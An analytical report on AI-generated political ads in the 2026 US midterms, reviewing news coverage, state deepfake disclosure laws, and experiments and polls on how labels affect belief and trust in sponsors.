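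In August, Curi and Deehan wrote in Axios that Massachusetts voters had no protection from AI deepfakes in the midterms. The state had no AI law against them, though a candidate could still have sued over a defamatory fake. The headline was less accurate because it contrasted Massachusetts with states that "ban political deepfakes", when 26 of the 29 states the article counted required labels instead. A voter might have concluded that Shortsleeve's ad would have been illegal in almost any other state, but in many of them a short disclaimer would have made it legal.

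AI material was still appearing in the last week of the campaign. *AI-generated campaign ads raise concerns about misleading voters ahead of elections* (Lehman, 2026), published in Cambridge Day on 30 October, reported that several candidates for governor and the Legislature were using AI-generated video, audio and photographs. The article focused on the risk of misleading voters, which was more useful to discuss than legal compliance because the state had no label law.

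North Carolina also had no label law. *Sunday Edition* (2026), a column from the Wilmington public radio station WHQR, discussed State Senator Michael Lee's AI ad about his Democratic opponent, Jessica Bichler, who had sent him a cease-and-desist letter. The columnist, an avowed AI sceptic, admitted that his first thought was "surely this should be illegal" and called that reaction somewhat illiberal. He then delayed the column for a week to question both candidates about the ad, including its political claims and the law.

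That was a sensible approach. Whether an ad's claims are true doesn't depend on whether its pictures are fake, so a fact-check of Lee's claims would have been just as useful if his campaign had hired actors instead of using AI. An ad can also be unpleasant and misleading but still legal.

In Maine, by contrast, the ad had a label. In April, the Bangor Daily News (2026) covered a deepfake ad from the Republican side about Graham Platner, a Democrat running for the US Senate. Governor Janet Mills, who was also running for the seat, had signed a labeling law the month before. The newspaper reported that the law "will require" political ads to disclose deepfakes and that this ad did so in its lower right corner.

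The future tense suggests that the requirement had not yet taken effect, so the sponsor may have labelled the ad voluntarily. If so, it is one of the ads that carry a disclaimer without needing one, which the Wesleyan count can't separate out. One interviewee, identified as Schmidt, accepted that the ad disclosed what it was but doubted that viewers would take that message away from it. The campaign of Senator Susan Collins, the Republican incumbent, denied that the ad was its own and said that AI ads "should be clearly labeled and should not be materially deceptive". Few of the politicians in these stories made both demands.

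### What the explainers left out

Hardly any of this coverage would have helped a voter work out whether a state's rule applied to a race for Congress. Robinson and the July article in Seven Days both discuss a video about a US House member, but neither mentions that federal law might override Vermont's rule in such a race. The omission is understandable, since Poitras's case was about free speech and no court seems to have settled whether federal law overrides the rule. But it made the law sound more certain than it was.

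Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) told a national audience that federal legislation was "essentially nonexistent" and that many states required disclosures on potentially deceptive ads. Both points are correct, but readers who assume that only federal rules apply to federal races could wrongly conclude that no House or Senate ad needs an AI disclaimer. Michigan's label law expressly covers federal races, while Louisiana's leaves them out.

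Coverage was better at explaining the difference between labelling an ad and banning it. Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, gave the clearest explanation in an article that the Kansas Press Association posted in October. She asked readers to imagine an ad with a fabricated video of a candidate confessing to a bribe, and to consider whether a state deepfake law would force it off the air. In many states, she explained, the ad could keep running with a warning, but Maryland prohibits certain deceptive deepfakes even if they carry one.

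Headlines were less reliable on this point than articles. Besides the headline about a "ban" in Massachusetts, Hermani's headline for Bridge Michigan referred to the state's "new deepfake law". Michigan's label requirement isn't limited to deepfakes, so a voter who read only the headline might have thought that an unlabelled ad with AI-generated farmland was lawful.

Goldin's Associated Press headline, which other outlets reprinted, could mislead in the opposite direction. The phrase "haven't stopped a lack of disclosure", used of state laws, sounds as if sponsors were defying them. Some may have been, but the candidates in her article include Bichler in North Carolina, where no law required a label, as well as Bruce Blakeman in New York, where one did.

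Reporters also tended to conflate legality with honesty. WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* (2025) is an extreme case. It begins with a cartoon-style picture of Shapiro holding a to-do list, and the reporter concedes it would be hard to mistake for the real governor. Calling such pictures misinformation blurs the distinction between deceptive and obviously fake images, which most label laws depend on. Randall Harp, a philosopher at the University of Vermont, gave Flavin a better reason to worry about obvious fakes. He compared them to retouched photographs in fashion magazines, which affect how people see themselves even though everybody knows they are manipulated. If he is right, an ad can do some harm without deceiving anybody or breaking any label law.

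The outlets gave practical advice least often. Robinson and Seven Days both made clear that Vermont's attorney general could investigate, but neither explained how a voter could report an ad. Neither mentioned that local prosecutors have the same powers or that a candidate shown in an ad can go to court. Axios mentioned that New York Democrats had asked election officials to investigate Blakeman's ad, so a New Yorker could at least guess where to send a complaint.

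No law in Pennsylvania, Massachusetts or North Carolina required an AI disclaimer, so no office there had grounds to investigate a missing one. News outlets could have helped voters by telling them that too. A Pennsylvanian who believed Shapiro's Facebook post and saw Garrity's ad without a label might have looked for somewhere to report it.

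## What experiments and polls show about labels

A label on an AI ad could inform viewers that the ad was made with AI, stop them from believing a scene that never happened, or change their opinion of the candidate who paid for the ad or the one it attacks. In experiments, viewers who noticed a label mostly accepted that AI was involved, but many still believed part of what a fake had shown them. Labels also tended to reduce trust in the sponsor, which gives campaigns a reason to leave them off.

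### Noticing that an ad uses AI

People are poor at spotting deepfakes unaided. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a UK experiment in which participants had to pick the one deepfake out of five videos. Only 21.6 percent succeeded, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

Clear labels greatly help people remember whether a statement came from a real video or a deepfake. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* reports an experiment in which people watched real and fake videos of President Biden, each labelled as one or the other. Participants later identified the source correctly 93.8 percent of the time for statements from deepfakes and 84.2 percent for statements from real videos, so they were more likely to mistake real footage for fake than the reverse.

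The labels on campaign ads are often much harder to see. When the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) tested disclaimers on a mock ad for a mayoral candidate, many viewers did not notice the text when it was small, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. In autumn 2025, Representative Mike Collins's Senate campaign in Georgia released a deepfake of Jon Ossoff saying he had only seen a farm on Instagram. A small on-screen disclaimer marked it as a spoof, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Viewers who missed the disclaimer would not have learned from it that the ad was a spoof.

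Viewers don't necessarily prefer the label that informs them best. When the research firm MediaScience tested AI labels on video ads, 42 percent of respondents preferred an icon to text, but the icon did the least to make people aware of the AI, according to Winslow's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*.

Earlier research summarised in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that people correctly connected the label "AI Generated" with AI, but took "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. A notice that says "manipulated" could therefore make even an AI-generated handshake seem dishonest.

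### Belief in a labelled fake

In the largest of these experiments on belief, *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts containing AI images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some participants saw a post with no label, and others saw it with one of several labels. After an unrelated task, everyone rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

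Every label reduced belief, but the plain AI label reduced it the least of those in the table. The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied.

| What the label conveyed | Date of experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| The post contained AI-generated media | October 2023 | −0.14 |
| Fact-checkers had reviewed the post (headed "False") | October 2023 | −0.23 |
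| The media was altered, manipulated or fabricated | October 2023 | −0.27 |
| AI generated the image, and it could mislead people | December 2023 | −0.34 |

A drop in belief of 0.14 would move a typical participant from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile, and a drop of 0.34 would move her to about the 37th. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like a post.

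Like the label in the top row, most state disclaimers disclose the use of AI without telling viewers that the scene is false. Michigan's criminal deepfake law and Vermont's Act 75 also require the notice to state that the speech or conduct did not occur. The results suggest that this fuller wording would do more to correct viewers' beliefs, although participants saw neither those exact sentences nor a campaign ad.

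The experiment used only misleading images, so it didn't test how labels affect accurate content. Wittenberg and colleagues cite other research in which an AI label made people doubt true headlines too, because they assumed AI had fabricated the whole story. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of UK adults, in which people thought an article was less accurate if they saw it labelled as AI-generated.

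The influence of video appears to be harder to counteract. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Two used a deepfake of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting that he took a bribe, and the third used one of a fictional vegan influencer admitting that she had eaten meat. Some participants first read a warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", followed by an explanation of the term. The table shows how many people thought the person was guilty and based that judgement on the video.

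| Before the deepfake, participants saw | Bribe (second experiment) | Eating meat (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 32 of 37 (86%) | 49 of 56 (88%) |
| A general warning that deepfakes exist | 25 of 40 (63%) | Not tested |
| A warning that this video was a deepfake | 16 of 34 (47%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |

In a control group that watched the bribe video with the incriminating words obscured, 5 of 48 people thought Carter was guilty based on the video. The specific warning reduced the deepfake's effect on perceived guilt, measured on a seven-point scale, by a little over 60 percent.

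Only some of the remaining influence came from people who didn't believe the warning. Across the three experiments, 129 people saw a warning and then said the video was a deepfake. About half of them (64) still relied on its content to conclude that the person was guilty.

This result probably overstates how irrational viewers are. John Carter is fictional, so participants may have treated the video as the story's account of what he had done. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this framing could explain some of the effect. Voters judging a real senator have years of other information about him. The groups were also small.

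*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in much larger groups. Its two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK, were about a fictional hit-and-run. In a deepfake podcast clip, a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the content was "likely to be false" reduced perceived guilt, but people who saw both the warning and the clip still rated the politician as more likely to be guilty than people who never saw the clip. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. Together, the warning and this information cut the clip's effect by only about half.

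Participants saw the warning by itself for at least five seconds before the clip. A line of small text during a 30-second ad would presumably have less effect.

An AI label has even less to correct when an ad makes an argument instead of showing a fake event. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policy. Labelling the messages as AI-generated did not significantly change how persuasive they were, even though 92 percent of participants believed the authorship labels, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*. This doesn't necessarily mean the labels failed, because an argument for a lower fuel tax is equally good or bad whoever wrote it, and a reader can accept the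 label and still find the argument convincing.

### Opinions of the target and the sponsor

A deepfake can hurt its target even when viewers don't believe it. In 2021, Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and colleagues showed real or fake political videos to more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake showed Representative Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters. Participants found the fakes much less believable than the real videos but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards (Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*). Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters.

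Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check right after watching the video. It made them less likely to think the footage was real, but it did not repair the politician's reputation. An AI disclaimer contains far less information than a fact-check, so it probably would not have repaired the damage either. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

Labels can also hurt the candidates who run the ads (Marketplace, *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*, 2024). In 2024 research led by Scott Brennen, New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed more than 1,000 people ads by fictional candidates, with and without AI disclaimers. Participants rated candidates whose ads had a disclaimer as "less trustworthy and less appealing", according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire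 on Candidates, Study Finds*. Labelled attack ads backfired on the candidate who ran them. People were also more willing to flag or report labelled ads, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

The AAPC Foundation's newer experiment separates the effect of the label from the effect of the AI. It used two versions of the mock mayoral ad with the same script, one with no AI-generated content and one with AI used for the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different respondents saw each version with or without the label "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

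Approval of the ad's message "declined sharply" as soon as the disclaimer appeared. Viewers also reported more mistrust even when the ad had used no AI, so visible flaws in AI footage can't be the only cause. Disclaimers in larger type reduced trust further, and people less familiar with technology reacted more strongly.

Campaigns & Elections gives no sample size or figures for the decline, so it is hard to tell how much a campaign would lose. The foundation's parent body also has an interest in the result, since its members make political ads and its advocacy director, Julie Sweet, used the findings to criticise current disclaimer rules. But the university researchers had already found a penalty for the sponsor, which makes the result more credible. Because their research came first, Campaign Trend Podcast's *The Disclaimer Effect* (2026) was wrong to call the foundation's study the first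 empirical research on the subject.

MediaScience reached a more favourable conclusion about labels on commercial ads. Ads with a text label shown throughout scored 49 for ad memory, compared with 36 for ads with no label. This is consistent with the political experiments, because viewers can remember an ad and still distrust it. The AAPC Foundation's respondents also paid more attention after the disclaimer appeared.

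### Unlabelled ads beside labelled ones

Voters in 2026 saw AI ads with and without labels, as well as ads that used no AI. If they came to expect labels on AI content, they might have assumed that unlabelled footage was real. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier research in which warnings on some items made items without warnings seem more credible, even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

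If so, labelling only some AI ads would have a drawback, because a Michigan voter who saw several labelled ads could become more trusting of an unlabelled deepfake, whether its sponsor had ignored the law or it reached her online from a state with no label law.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning about deepfakes made people less sure that Carter was guilty, even when the confession video they saw, in which an actor played Carter, was not a deepfake. Spearing and colleagues found that people who had read the deepfake warning also trusted the voiceover introducing the witness less. But they showed each person only one deepfake, so they could not test how a label affects the next video someone sees.

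General suspicion is also harmful because it helps politicians deny real footage. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, told Axios that he worried more about this than about fakes duping people. Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment supports his concern. When they wrongly flagged the genuine confession as a deepfake, the share of people who found Carter guilty because of the video fell from 90 to 66 percent.

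It isn't clear whether false trust or general suspicion was more common during the midterms. Both could have happened, perhaps to different viewers.

### Whether campaigns have a reason to omit the label

If a label reduces support for the sponsor, a campaign that is free to choose has an incentive to leave it off. Research by Higher Ground Labs, which invests in campaign technology, found that teams with the expertise to use AI well made ads as persuasive as those by human-only teams, according to AAPC. An unlabelled AI ad could therefore be as persuasive as a conventional one and cheaper to make, but a label would remove some of that advantage. Fines as small as Michigan's would hardly change the incentive to omit it.

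Being caught using AI might hurt a campaign more than disclosing it. In a May 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, reported in Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 44.7 percent said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they "discovered" that the campaign had used AI to write its materials. For 44.3 percent it would make no difference, and 11 percent said they would be more likely to support the candidate. Some of the 44.7 percent would surely stay with their party's candidate in a real election. Still, a campaign has to weigh the certain harm from a label against the chance that a journalist or opponent will reveal the AI anyway.

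The best test of the incentive argument would be to compare the same sponsors in different states. If they label ads in Michigan but not in Ohio, the law is probably the reason. The Wesleyan Media Project has not published the state figures needed for this comparison. The fall in its national disclosure rate fits the argument, but better detection could explain part of the fall.

Campaigns don't always behave as the argument implies. Collins in Georgia and the Texas Republicans Ken Paxton and Kat Wall all labelled AI ads, although neither state required it. They may have been following a platform's rules or protecting themselves against accusations of deception. They also risked little by labelling the ads, because Paxton's and Wall's labels came at the end and Collins's was small enough to miss.

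The consultants who make the ads reported little response to the laws. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports a March survey of 213 members, with a margin of error of 6.7 points. About two-thirds were very or somewhat familiar with state disclosure laws or proposals, but most of those asked had not changed how they worked because of them. They may have been ignoring the rules, or they may have had few AI ads to label. FiftyPlusOne notes that only 15 percent of consultants called generating creative content a valuable use of AI.

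FiftyPlusOne also suggests that many AI videos are meant to excite online supporters and raise money, not to persuade undecided voters. A label would hurt the sponsors of such videos less, because their audience already agrees with them.

The penalty could lead campaigns that obey the law to avoid even harmless uses of AI. Some laws, such as Wisconsin's, require a notice even on a harmless AI clip. If the notice makes viewers distrust the whole ad, a campaign is better off paying for stock footage. The same law might do little to stop a sponsor who is willing to break it.

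On balance, the incentive to omit a label looks real, but the available figures can't show how many of the 2026 omissions it explains.

### What voters say they want

Voters overwhelmingly favour disclosure. Verasight, which paid for its own poll, asked whether a campaign that uses AI to "write, edit, or generate campaign messages" should have to disclose it. Its respondents answered as follows:

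| When disclosure should be required | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Always | 73.7% |
| Only for images, video or audio | 9.9% |
| Only for misleading or deceptive content | 8.0% |
| Never | 3.5% |
| Not sure | 4.8% |

Most people therefore chose a broader rule than the state laws provide. Wisconsin's law is closest to the second option, and Colorado's to the third. Read literally, the first option would require a notice on an email if a volunteer had used a chatbot to correct its grammar. The question did not mention such cases, the penalties, or that a deepfake may keep much of its influence even when labeled. It therefore measures support for openness better than support for any particular law.

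The AAPC Foundation commissioned a survey of 1,568 likely voters on whether certain uses of AI were acceptable with and without a notice. Greenwood (2026) reported the results on 9 October in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*. The consultants' own survey in March made a similar comparison, but on whether each use was ethical.

| Use of AI | People asked | Objected without a notice | Objected with a notice |
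|---|---|---|---|
| Video of an opponent saying something they never said | Likely voters | 95% | 93% |
| A voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate | Likely voters | 84% | 80% |
| Fundraising emails and texts | Likely voters | 51% | 46% |
| Audio of a candidate reading their own printed quote | Consultants | 76% | 40% |
| Invented testimonials from "typical supporters" | Consultants | 91% | 69% |

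A notice reduced voters' objections by no more than five points, but consultants' by 22 and 36 points. Part of that difference comes from the examples. Audio of a real quote is less deceptive than a video of invented words, and people may object to a fabricated video because it is unfair to the opponent, which a label doesn't fix. But voters also objected to an AI version of the campaign's own candidate, whether or not the campaign disclosed it. Many consultants seem to think disclosure solves the problem, while most voters still object to the practice itself.

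People can find an ad unacceptable and still think the law should allow it, so these answers don't show that 93 percent of voters want a ban.

In a Marist University survey in March 2026, 85 percent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne. Rafferty (2026) reported in October that 43 percent of voters in a poll by Scripps News and Talker Research said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign.

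The 43 percent figure doesn't measure how many people AI ads deceived, because voters who never discovered the deception could not report it, and others may have wrongly concluded that a real ad was fake. Labels might also increase reports of deception. In *The (Un)desirable shield*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,373 people about AI-generated disinformation in the 2024 election and found that exposure to warning labels made respondents think the disinformation had a greater effect on themselves and on the public.

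Polls and experiments conflict most clearly over what labels can achieve. Large majorities want campaigns to label their ads, and participants in the New York University study also preferred labels, but in experiments labels only partly correct false beliefs. People may still want them because they feel entitled to know how a campaign made its ad. Polls and experiments agree more on deepfakes of opponents. Voters say these videos are unacceptable even with a label, and experiments suggest that labeled videos can still do harm.

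### The effect on votes in 2026

None of these results can be used to estimate effects on votes. Participants in the experiments mostly judged fictional people or single posts, usually within minutes and without seeing an opponent's reply. Voters in 2026 might have seen the same ad 20 times, or looked at their phones while it played. In Hameleers's experiment, a second viewing did further damage to Pelosi's reputation, but the damage largely faded after a few days without the video. Although the experiment did not measure votes, this suggests that a deepfake released in the last weekend of a campaign could matter more than the same one released in June.

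Polls can't establish what changed people's minds, because people don't reliably know themselves. After the 2024 election, CSMaP researchers concluded that limited data and poor disclosure made AI's role difficult to determine. The Wesleyan list improved the record of which ads ran in 2026, but not of who watched them or noticed a label.

A campaign could better estimate a label's effect by running the same AI ad with the label in some randomly chosen areas and without it in others, then comparing the results. The unlabelled version would be illegal in a state whose label law covered the ad.
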